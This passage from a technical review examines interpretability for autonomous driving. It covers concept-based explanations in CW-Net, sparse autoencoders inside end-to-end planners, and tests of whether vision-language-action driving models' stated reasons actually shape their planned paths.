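Kenny and colleagues also fitted a relationship between the score and the car's speed across their tests. The score that corresponded to a speed of zero accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this event. But moving the car changed its whole view of the scene as well as its distance from the parked cars, so the test is good evidence against the driver's first idea but weaker evidence that closeness was the exact cause.

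At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. This time the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the run, the car still stopped at the same place.

The researchers stretched the timelines of the two runs until the recordings lined up, then measured the remaining distance between them. It was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. The two runs were nearly identical, so the cone can't have been necessary for the stop. This experiment is cleaner than the first test because removing the cone changed much less about the situation than moving the car had. It doesn't show what at that location resembled a stopped vehicle to the planner.

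In the third test, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver could reasonably believe that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But CW-Net's score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

The researchers later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because separate rule-based safety systems overrode it. The driver was right to be more cautious.

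The cyclist test is the best argument for CW-Net. Someone watching from the pavement would have thought the car handled cyclists well, and each further safe stop would have strengthened that impression. The dashboard also helps engineers narrow down the fault. If the cyclist appears on the map of detected objects but the concept score stays near zero, the engineer should look at the planner before retraining perception.

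These are three selected events with one kind of planner. The preprint includes no road test in which a comparable driver approached the cyclist without seeing the scores, so the driver may have slowed down partly for other reasons, although a run of safe stops would normally make a person bolder.

### Whether the explanations help other people

The preprint follows the road tests with an online study of 120 people. Participants saw reconstructions of the three situations from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation for each situation, and the other received a generic explanation, so that both had a similar amount to take in. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, such as that the cone had stopped the car.

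On the 7-point scale, the CW-Net group gave an average rating of 3.37 and the control group 5.46. The gap is about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings within the groups, a very large effect for a study of this kind. Ratings also varied more in the CW-Net group (standard deviation 1.63, compared with 0.89), so some people evidently found the explanations much more convincing than others did.

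But a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the car. The explanation "close to another vehicle" gives a different cause, so anyone who simply believed the screen would agree less with the idea about the pick-up zone. A group shown a specific but false explanation might also have given lower ratings. In the study by Furby and colleagues, concept sliders sometimes increased trust without justification, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

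The published version tests prediction more directly. MIT News describes larger online simulation studies, based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, in which CW-Net's explanations significantly helped people predict how a self-driving car would behave. This is closer to the usefulness test for a label, because participants have to predict the car's behaviour correctly rather than reject a particular mistake.

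*MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, The Rundown AI's newsletter summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that one study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from the 99 people who remained after attention checks, and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. That is a harder comparison than the preprint's generic explanation, since speed and steering can themselves help people anticipate what a car will do. The newsletter reports that the concepts improved people's predictions even during surprising events.

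The recordings for the second study came from public roads, but a person was driving the car, so they show traffic reacting to a human driver and not to the planner's choices. This also helps reconcile the two institutions' accounts. MIT News places the road tests on a private track, while Tomov also mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas.

A good prediction also has to come in time. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must avoid distracting them. An online participant can give the screen full attention, but a safety driver who looks down to read "close to cyclist: 1%" stops watching the cyclist. None of the studies shows that CW-Net reduces crashes.

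### How far the explanations are faithful

Both institutions describe CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful, meaning that the displayed concepts determine what the car does. Tomov contrasts this with systems that produce explanations in ordinary language, which people can understand but may be inaccurate. In MIT News, Kenny says the design gives "certain guarantees around the explanations".

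In the main design, the new reward layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores are guaranteed to determine which path the planner chooses. Heatmaps and linear probes can't offer this guarantee, because the network would make the same decision without them. But the design doesn't guarantee that the concept names a driver reads next to the scores describe them accurately.

**The names are often wrong.** In the preprint, the concepts' precision averaged 23% and their recall averaged 77% on scenes that CW-Net hadn't seen in training. If a concept has 23% precision, roughly three out of four of its detections are false. Mean accuracy was 54%.

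Some of the scenes counted as false detections may contain the concept but lack its label, and an average can hide large differences between concepts. The published version may also do better, since MIT News says the 130 million examples help it detect concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But the newsletter's summary of the *Nature* paper still mentions classification errors in the validation results.

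Kenny and colleagues reply that a false detection can still be a faithful explanation. No vehicle was blocking the road next to the cone, but the planner braked because it treated the scene as one with a stopped vehicle. The reply is sound if the driver understands that "Approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" describes the state of the planner. A driver who reads it as a report about the road will often be misled.

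**In the parked-car test, the concept scores didn't affect the car's choice of path.** The test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and showed its scores to the driver. The classifier therefore worked more like a linear probe, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The evidence that "close to another vehicle" explains the stops is that its score rose as the car stopped and fell as it started. The other vehicle may well have been the real cause, but something else in the scene could have changed both the score and the car's behavior.

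The concept scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. It is likely in CW-Net partly because the network trains the concept scores and the driving decisions together, the scheme that Margeloiu and colleagues found to leak most.

It also has to rank 146 paths through the same scene. If the scores described only the scene, they would be the same for every path, and so would the rewards. Some differences between paths are legitimate, because a path that swings wide stays farther from the parked cars. But CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner even though its concepts often describe the scene incorrectly. The simplest explanation is that small differences between the scores also carry information that none of the concept names describes.

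Researchers could measure how much information leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), for example, proposes separate scores for leaked information about the decision and about other concepts, and reports that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone changes its concepts. Leakage wouldn't make the display useless. In the cone test, the concept score correctly suggested that removing the cone would make no difference. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. Still, leakage would weaken the claim that the car braked because of the concept on the screen.

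An engineer can test that claim on a recording of the stop by setting one concept to zero for every candidate path and recalculating the rewards. In the earlier table, removing ASV changes the rewards to −0.30 for stopping, −0.20 for driving on and −0.60 for steering left. The car would now drive on, so the ASV scores were necessary for the stop. If the car still stopped, the highest percentage on the screen would have been a poor guide to why it stopped. Even if removing a concept changes the car's decision, the test doesn't show whether the score's effect came from the named concept or from leaked information.

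**A missing concept is harder to interpret than a present one.** The researchers respond to the low cyclist score by arguing that a concept's absence can itself reveal a fault, as it did in the third test. This is fair for the main design, where the reward layer can't reliably account for a cyclist the classifier misses, so a low score is a warning about the planner. In the variant from the parked-car test, the same low score could mean only that the classifier had failed while the planner was handling the cyclist properly.

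The score doesn't identify the fault, though. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that CW-Net may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss was ineffective. Their analysis of the road test, which required engineers to examine the inputs, instead found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. More training scenes or a different loss would do little to fix that.

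The warning also depends on someone noticing that a number is too low. This is fairly easy when a cyclist is in plain view and "close to cyclist" is on the screen, but much harder when the hazard is something the list of concepts doesn't include, such as a fallen crate.

The planner isn't the only system that can brake the car. In Tomov's own account of the cyclist test, the backup system braked, and CW-Net has no access to how that system makes decisions. This contradicts his statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The scores accurately reflected a planner that wasn't taking the cyclist into account, but they couldn't explain why the car stopped. A dashboard would need to show which system is in control as well as the concept scores, so that the driver can tell a planned stop from one made by the backup system.

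## Finding concepts inside end-to-end driving networks

In CW-Net's cyclist test, the researchers could trace the fault to the planner because the perception system had listed the cyclist. In end-to-end driving, a single network learns to plan a path from camera images and may never produce such a list. If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, an engineer may have only unnamed activations to inspect.

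### What changes when one network does everything

A conventional driving system turns camera images into a list of objects, which an engineer can compare with the road, and then computes a path from that list. An end-to-end network computes its path from a set of activations instead. Training jointly adjusts the part of the network that produces the activations and the part that computes the path, in order to improve the path.

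Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain why developers accept this. Training a perception system separately makes it better at detecting objects, but that may do little to improve the car's path, and its list of objects omits other information in the images. An end-to-end network can keep whatever information helps it drive. But when it fails, engineers may struggle to tell which part caused the failure. It can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's current speed and neglecting the cameras.

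Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems still produce readable intermediate outputs, such as object lists, lane maps or grids of occupied space, even though all their parts are trained to improve the final path. These outputs help with debugging, but a correct object list doesn't guarantee a safe path. Two studies from 2026 instead looked for concepts in the networks' activations.

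### Inserting an SAE before the scores

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied two end-to-end networks, GTRS and iPad. Like CW-Net's planner, both score candidate paths and choose the best. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), GTRS takes its candidates from a fixed collection and from a generator that turns random noise into paths. iPad starts with a small set of proposals and refines them step by step.

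Both networks learned to predict how well each path would do on a benchmark called NAVSIM. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) gives the formula for the extended version of its score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

The first four terms cover rules: causing no collision (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). The others measure progress (EP), time to a possible collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC). Every term has a maximum of 1. A path that leaves the road can score 0 however much progress it makes. A path that makes only half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores (2.5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.84.

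GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each term of the score. iPad concentrates on the overall score, so it is harder to tell which term a feature affects.

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an SAE into the layer just before the scores. That layer has a separate set of activations for each candidate path, so the same feature can have one value for turning left and another for going straight. The driving network stays frozen, and its heads compute the scores from the SAE's rebuilt activations.

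### Dictionary size against driving score

An SAE that rebuilds the activations badly could worsen the driving it is supposed to explain. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore ran GTRS with each of 12 SAEs, six of which are shown in the table. To get the "own state" figure, they found the feature that correlates best with each of three signals (the car's speed, acceleration and route command), then averaged the correlations.

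| SAE | Features | Active at once | Variation explained | Own state | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| Top-k | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |

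Better reconstruction again did not reliably mean better driving. The SAE with 128 features explained more of the variation than the one with 64, but GTRS drove worse with it. The largest SAEs gave the best driving scores, but they spread information such as speed over more features. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the SAE with 256 features, which had no dead features and matched the car's own state best. Inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497.

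The archetypal SAE, which ties its features to clusters of real activations, did much worse. The researchers suspect that it memorised particular drives, because NAVSIM contains many similar scenes from the same drive.

The chosen SAE isn't very sparse, since a quarter of its features are active for every path. Motzkus and Bernhard looked for a layer of moderate size, such as 256 activations. If the layer has 256, the dictionary is no larger than the layer, and some features probably still combine several concepts.

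The scores are hard to compare with results elsewhere because Motzkus and Bernhard don't say which set of scenes they used. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), which introduced GTRS, reports 45.3 out of 100 for its best single model on Navhard, a set of harder scenes.

### Naming the features

To name a feature, the researchers collected the scenes that activated it most and grouped it with features that were active in similar scenes. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

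They then used concept relevance propagation, the method Achtibat and colleagues had applied to the northern flicker, to make a heatmap for each feature separately. In one scene, two features highlighted the same car ahead at two different moments, because GTRS's input joins two camera images side by side. Another feature, number 162, responded to yellow markings at left turns. It was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the path GTRS chose, which went straight. An engineer who looked only at activations would have seen that GTRS detected the left turn, but not that the feature counted against the chosen path.

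The heatmaps can also mislead. A feature for lighting or weather has no particular place in the image, and a feature for the car's own speed doesn't depend on the image. In GTRS, the network's design tends to produce strong highlights in the centre of the image, whatever the feature represents.

Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to find a clear meaning for every feature. They don't report how many features they could name, and they don't test those names on new scenes. The label "car ahead" is therefore plausible, but it still has to be checked for precision, recall and near misses.

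### A camera the network ignored

Motzkus and Bernhard removed one input at a time to find out which ones the features depend on. When they removed iPad's rear camera, the features' activations didn't change. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera, so small changes to its image would not affect the prediction.

This is strong evidence that iPad doesn't use the camera, and it doesn't depend on naming any feature correctly. An engineer could have found the same fault without an SAE by comparing the planned paths with and without the camera. The fault could matter when a faster car approaches from behind during a lane change.

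One possible reason is that the benchmark penalises only collisions that are the car's fault, which usually excludes being hit from behind. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that other networks trained on NAVSIM may ignore the rear camera too. But *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a different NAVSIM planner crossing a junction with its attention focused on the rear camera. This doesn't prove that the image improved the decision, but unlike iPad, this planner evidently doesn't ignore the rear camera.

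### Why "car ahead" affected the traffic-light score

To link features to GTRS's heads, the researchers first used gradients to find likely candidates. They then replaced each candidate feature with its average value and measured how much a head's output *f* changed:

effect of feature *i* = average of |*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z* with *z*ᵢ set to its average)|

The "car ahead" features affected every head. Some of these effects make sense, since a vehicle in front limits progress and can be hit. For candidate paths that would probably hit the vehicle, the features influenced the two collision-related heads much more strongly, as they should.

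The influence on the traffic-light head is harder to justify. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often means there is a junction or a traffic light. A network that relied on this correlation might judge a red light less reliably when no other car was waiting.

The measurement shows that the features affect the head but doesn't prove this explanation. If the scenes that activate feature 58 most contain traffic lights as well as cars, the feature may partly represent the lights, and "car ahead" would be an incomplete label. An engineer could test this by removing only the light from an image, then only the car from the original.

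The traffic-light head also gives its highest score to scenes without a traffic light, so those scenes would reveal little about how it recognises a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring scenes instead, and suggest that future networks should have heads that respond to violations.

### Suppressing three features

The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They evaluated the change using the benchmark's actual scores, not GTRS's own predicted scores.

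| | SAE unchanged | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The score rose by 0.096 overall compared with the unchanged SAE and by 0.069 compared with GTRS without an SAE. The second figure is the fairer measure because inserting the SAE had lowered the score. That gain may not come entirely from removing harmful features. The SAE with 1,024 features and 128 active raised the score by 0.028 with nothing suppressed, so small reconstruction errors can apparently help by accident.

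The lost progress had little effect on the score because a drop of 0.10 in progress lowers the weighted average by only 5 × 0.10/16 = 0.03, whereas the rule terms multiply the whole score. A path that made no progress but was otherwise perfect would still get 11/16 = 0.69, more than GTRS's average. In the sample scenes, the altered network did choose more moderate paths that stayed in their lane. Leaving the drivable area less often is a real improvement, but part of the gain may come from driving more cautiously.

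**Motzkus and Bernhard don't report using separate data to choose the three features and to test suppressing them.** They give the results on NAVSIM's evaluation data, although they held out entire drives for testing in a different measurement. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* also uses held-out drives to choose between versions of its network. Without such a split, the features might happen to suit the scenes in the evaluation. The researchers chose them by their influence on the heads, so the risk is smaller than if they had tried thousands of combinations and kept the best.

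They also report no comparison with suppressing three random features, or with giving progress less weight when GTRS chooses a path. If giving progress less weight produced a similar gain, an engineer would not need the SAE.

None of the three suppressed features has a name in the paper. The researchers could therefore change the network's behaviour without knowing which concept they had removed. A feature that lowers the average score might still be essential in a rare situation, and without a label an engineer wouldn't know which situations to check.

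### A second study with a single camera

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a simpler network that takes images from only a front camera. The car's last four seconds of motion and its route instruction (straight, left or right) set the starting values of a list of 384 activations, called the query. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image to the query. From the final query, the network generates 50 five-second paths, predicts each path's average distance from the one the human driver took, and chooses the path with the smallest predicted distance.

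They trained the network on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset that focuses on rare situations. On the validation data, its chosen paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 metres for a version of GTRS. This is competitive, so their findings don't come from an unusually weak planner.

Their SAE has 384 features, of which 24 can be active at once, so it is much sparser than the one Motzkus and Bernhard chose. It decomposes the query before the network generates any paths, so changing a feature can alter the candidate paths as well as their scores. Motzkus and Bernhard could change only the scores.

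**Route and speed.** Many features formed four groups, for slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Gagvani and colleagues recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy by checking which group was most active. But the network receives that instruction as an input, so the result mainly shows that the query still contains it. The separate accuracies for each direction also imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

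To measure how much the features depended on the image, the researchers ran 9,000 images with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and motion without the image. These shares depend on the chosen conditions, which contrasted a stopped car with a moving one, but they are a good reason not to assume that a feature describes the scene.

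Gagvani and colleagues then changed the image while keeping the network's other inputs fixed. A vision-language model examined 1,000 scenes and proposed a usable edit for 615, including 193 green lights turned red and 145 added pedestrians. An image editor made the edits. In one example, turning the light red changed several features and made the network plan a full stop.

This is closer to the test needed for feature 58, but the editor sometimes changed more than the researchers had asked for. In one scene, it added an oddly placed stop sign but also deleted parked cars, so an engineer couldn't attribute the network's response to the sign alone.

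The researchers also amplified individual features and measured the effect on planned braking. Amplifying features that responded to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian should tend to increase braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of the interventions, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between how strongly a feature responded to an edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so the response accounted for about 3% of the variation in the effect.

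Some features had much clearer effects. Feature 137 increased braking in all 64 test scenes, although it belongs to the group for fast straight driving. An engineer who labelled it after that group could easily expect it to make the car go faster. In unedited scenes too, a feature's correlation with braking predicted the direction of its effect only 57% of the time.

Finally, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network, called an adapter, that uses the SAE's features to correct the predicted distances. This reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. Unlike Motzkus and Bernhard, they included controls. An adapter that received the raw activations reduced the distance by 2.74%, and one with an initially untrained encoder, trained along with the adapter, reduced it by 2.86%. The SAE itself therefore contributed less than 1 percentage point,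 or roughly 1 centimetre.

They report these results on the validation data, whose loss they also used to decide when to stop training the adapters, and they describe no further test of the correction on untouched data. All three adapters had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more convincing than the size of the gain. But the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, which would show whether 1 centimetre is more than chance.

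### From benchmark scores to the road

Neither study put its altered network in a real car. Gagvani and colleagues tested theirs only in open loop, meaning the network plans a path but never drives it. In a closed-loop test, each decision affects what happens next, so a small error can take the car into situations unlike those in its training data.

Closeness to a human driver's path is a poor predictor of closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven methods and found no significant correlation between the two. One method had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score in simulation. The adapter's 5-centimetre improvement is therefore weak evidence of better driving.

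NAVSIM scores are more informative, though Motzkus and Bernhard overstate their result by calling it improved closed-loop behaviour. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation. There, the network plans once, and other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The second version is closer to a closed loop because it adds a follow-up stage with artificial views that depend on the car's first move.

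Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the older NAVSIM score and driving scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation. Of the NAVSIM score's individual terms, progress correlated most strongly, at 0.83, compared with 0.71 for staying in the drivable area and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision and drivable-area scores but came fifth in the simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive can multiply a score by 0.7 each time a car drives too slowly.

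This matters for the altered GTRS, which made about 16% less progress. In a closed loop, the lost progress could offset some of the benefit of staying on the road, or even outweigh it. But an engineer can't use results from eight methods with different designs to predict the effect of changing three features in one network, and would have to test the altered network in a closed loop.

The evidence for the benchmarks also comes from simulation. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its score agreed with simulated closed-loop results better than an older open-loop score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two-stage version and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. A higher EPDMS is a reason to try a modified network in such a simulator and then on a closed course with a safety driver. The score can't show how drivers behind the car would react to its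 slower driving, because in the recordings they were following a different driver.

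## When the driving model explains itself in sentences

The end-to-end networks in the SAE studies produce a path but no explanation, so researchers had to look for concepts in their activations. Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a path and text, such as "Slow down for the cyclist entering the lane". An engineer then has to find out whether the sentence has anything to do with why the car slowed down, instead of finding a word for a unit.

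### Three ways to connect a reason and a path

Most of these models build on a vision-language model. Its language model takes in the camera images and text such as the route instruction, then writes the reason piece by piece, basing each piece on that input and on what it has already written. The same language model can produce the path as a series of codes for short movements, or a separate network can produce it using the language model's activations.

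Let *x* be the input (images, recent motion and route), *r* the reason, τ the path and *h* a set of activations computed from *x*. There are three basic designs:

| Design | Reason computed from | Path computed from | If someone replaces the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first | *x* | *x* and *r* | The path may change |
| Shared state | *h* | *h* | The path stays the same |
| Reason afterwards | *x* and τ | *x* | The path stays the same |

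The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that when the text and the action come from a shared state, the text may explain the action after the fact instead of determining it. This can happen even when the model writes the reason first. Unlike the decision layer of a strict concept bottleneck, the part of the model that produces the path still has direct access to the images, so the model can learn to ignore its own text.

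### From captioned videos to Alpamayo

The first step was to collect explanations of human driving. BDD-X, a 2018 dataset, paired driving videos with explanations people had written. DriveGPT4 used such data to train a language model that answers questions about a driving video and predicts the car's speed and steering. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving but didn't control the car. Its successor, LINGO-2, generated both the commentary and the car's path, and Wayve tested it on public roads.

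NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises the explanations in much of the earlier training data. Some only advise caution, and others cite irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some annotators had watched the whole clip, so their explanations refer to events that hadn't happened when the driver acted. A model trained on such explanations learns to write reasons that couldn't have influenced the decision. NVIDIA therefore built a dataset in which each explanation links a specific driving decision to evidence visible beforehand.

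Alpamayo-R1 writes its reasoning before it produces a path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the same order in the model's built-in instructions. A separate network turns the result into a smooth path of about six seconds.

The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and handles up to seven cameras. It can also name a manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lane. NVIDIA says the model produces the path and the reason jointly. It recommends using the model to label data and train smaller models. The smallest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November 2026 and is meant to run in the car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. A car at 50 km/h travels a little over 2 metres in that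 time.

Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing a reason only when needed. If it treats a scene as routine and the car brakes unexpectedly, an engineer may have no written reason to examine.

### Predicting the action before the reason

A model from May 2026 deliberately reverses the order. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, argue that a network can't explain a decision without knowing what it decided. Their model takes one dashboard-camera image and calculates probabilities for four actions: driving forward, stopping or slowing, turning left and turning right. It then passes these probabilities, along with image features, to the part that selects reasons from a fixed list of 21:

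actions = *A*(*x*), reasons = *R*(*x*, actions)

The model learns both tasks together, but once it is trained, the reason it selects can't affect the action. Learning to give reasons also made little difference to the actions. Their scores varied by only about 1 percentage point, however much weight the reasons had in training.

The researchers introduced a Joint F1 score, which counts a prediction as correct only if both the action and the reason match the human labels. The model scored 0.487, compared with 0.462 for an earlier method. An F1 score isn't a share of cases, so this doesn't mean, as the researchers claim, that the model made the right decision for the right reason in 48.7% of cases. A reason that matches the annotator's may also not be the one the network used.

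The averages also hide poor results on rare hazards. The category "obstacle: rider", one of the reasons the model can give, had 233 examples in the dataset and scored 0.114. "Obstacle: others", the likely category for a fallen crate, scored zero.

On the same dataset, a concept bottleneck model scored lower for both reasons (0.412 against 0.551) and actions (0.661 against 0.710). But its concept scores determine its actions, while the other model's more accurate reasons have no influence on what that model does.

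### Whether the text depends on the scene

A model's sentence about a cyclist doesn't explain its response to the cyclist if it would have written the same sentence without seeing one. DriveBench (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers depend on the images by asking 12 vision-language models about driving scenes with clean images, corrupted images and no images. The models often still gave plausible answers when the images were degraded or missing, relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. Such answers can even be correct, since a model that answers "going straight" about every car will often be right.

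*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder skill of identifying which visible objects matter to the car's behaviour. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing doesn't matter yet but would after stepping out, and a parked car to the side doesn't matter at all. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below the roughly 46% expected from guessing, given that most questions have two possible answers and the rest have four.

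The researchers also asked for a new path under a changed premise, such as a red light instead of a green one. Most models either overreacted or kept almost the same path. Across models, there was no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on the questions and accuracy on the paths. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the correct paths were synthetic. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score on questions as evidence of good planning. One such score is Alpamayo 2 Super's, which NVIDIA says ranks first of 37 models on LingoQA, Wayve's question-answering test.

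Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took recorded driving scenes, found the object a model had given as its reason, and used an image editor to erase it along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, another driving model. When the models explained the edited scenes, they never treated the erased object as still present. But the new path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet the path stayed about the same.

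### Agreement without influence

The simplest way to check an explanation is to see whether the car does what the sentence describes. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model's stated decision was to move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. They also edited the reason, without changing the images, to see how far the path moved. Their edits included deleting the reason, rewriting it to state a different decision, and replacing the decision with one from another scene.

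A model may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table gives average shifts in metres on the same set of recorded drives.

| Model | Path matches stated side | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
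|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's sentences agree with its paths, but deleting the text changes the path much more than changing what the text says. The sentences and paths may agree because the model also receives a driving instruction. "Turn left" could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, without either affecting the other.

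Alpamayo 1.5 has the opposite pattern. Its path responds to what the text means, although even the most effective text edit moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Yet the side it said it would move to matched its path less than half the time. The test may exaggerate this mismatch, because many of the statements may concern small nudges around an obstacle, and the car could have returned to the centre of its lane or followed a bend by the end of the path. A fairer test would check the car's position alongside the obstacle.

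*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from Uber, found the same split between agreement and influence. It tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and checked whether each model sped up, held its speed or slowed down as its text called for. ORION agreed with its text in 74% to 100% of the road segments, depending on the scenario and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car, partly because it braked early and its text still called for slowing down when it was barely moving.

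They then replaced the text. As a control, they reinserted each model's own words, which changed nothing. For ORION, they took a text from a moment when the car had braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road:

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
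| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affects ORION's path, but its meaning doesn't, since a meaningless string had nearly twice the effect. ORION's explanations probably agree with its driving so often because the same images lead to both the sentence and the braking. An engineer who measured only agreement would have ranked ORION's explanations above Alpamayo's.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text here too. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned path on an empty road, and text about accelerating lengthened it. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the false text about a car had left the vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position.

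Nguyen and colleagues call this influence strong, whereas Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. They differ more on the size of the effect than on its direction. Alpamayo was trained on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images probably make it rely more on text, so their figures are upper limits. The recorded drives are closer to its training data and better indicate the effect on the road.

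Images can also change how the car drives without changing its explanation. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment on Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the image altered the car's actions, in some cases causing collisions, while the stated reason stayed the same. An engineer reading the log would see the altered path, but the explanation would not account for it.

### Training the reason and the path to agree

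During training, developers can reward a model for acting in line with its stated reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs, improved this consistency by 37%. The publicly released version of that model didn't receive this training, according to Manalu and colleagues, but Alpamayo 1.5 did. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1.

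*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes one such reward. It compares the probability *p* that the model gives its own path with and without the reason:

reward = tanh(α[ln *p*(τ | *x*, *r*) − ln *p*(τ | *x*)])

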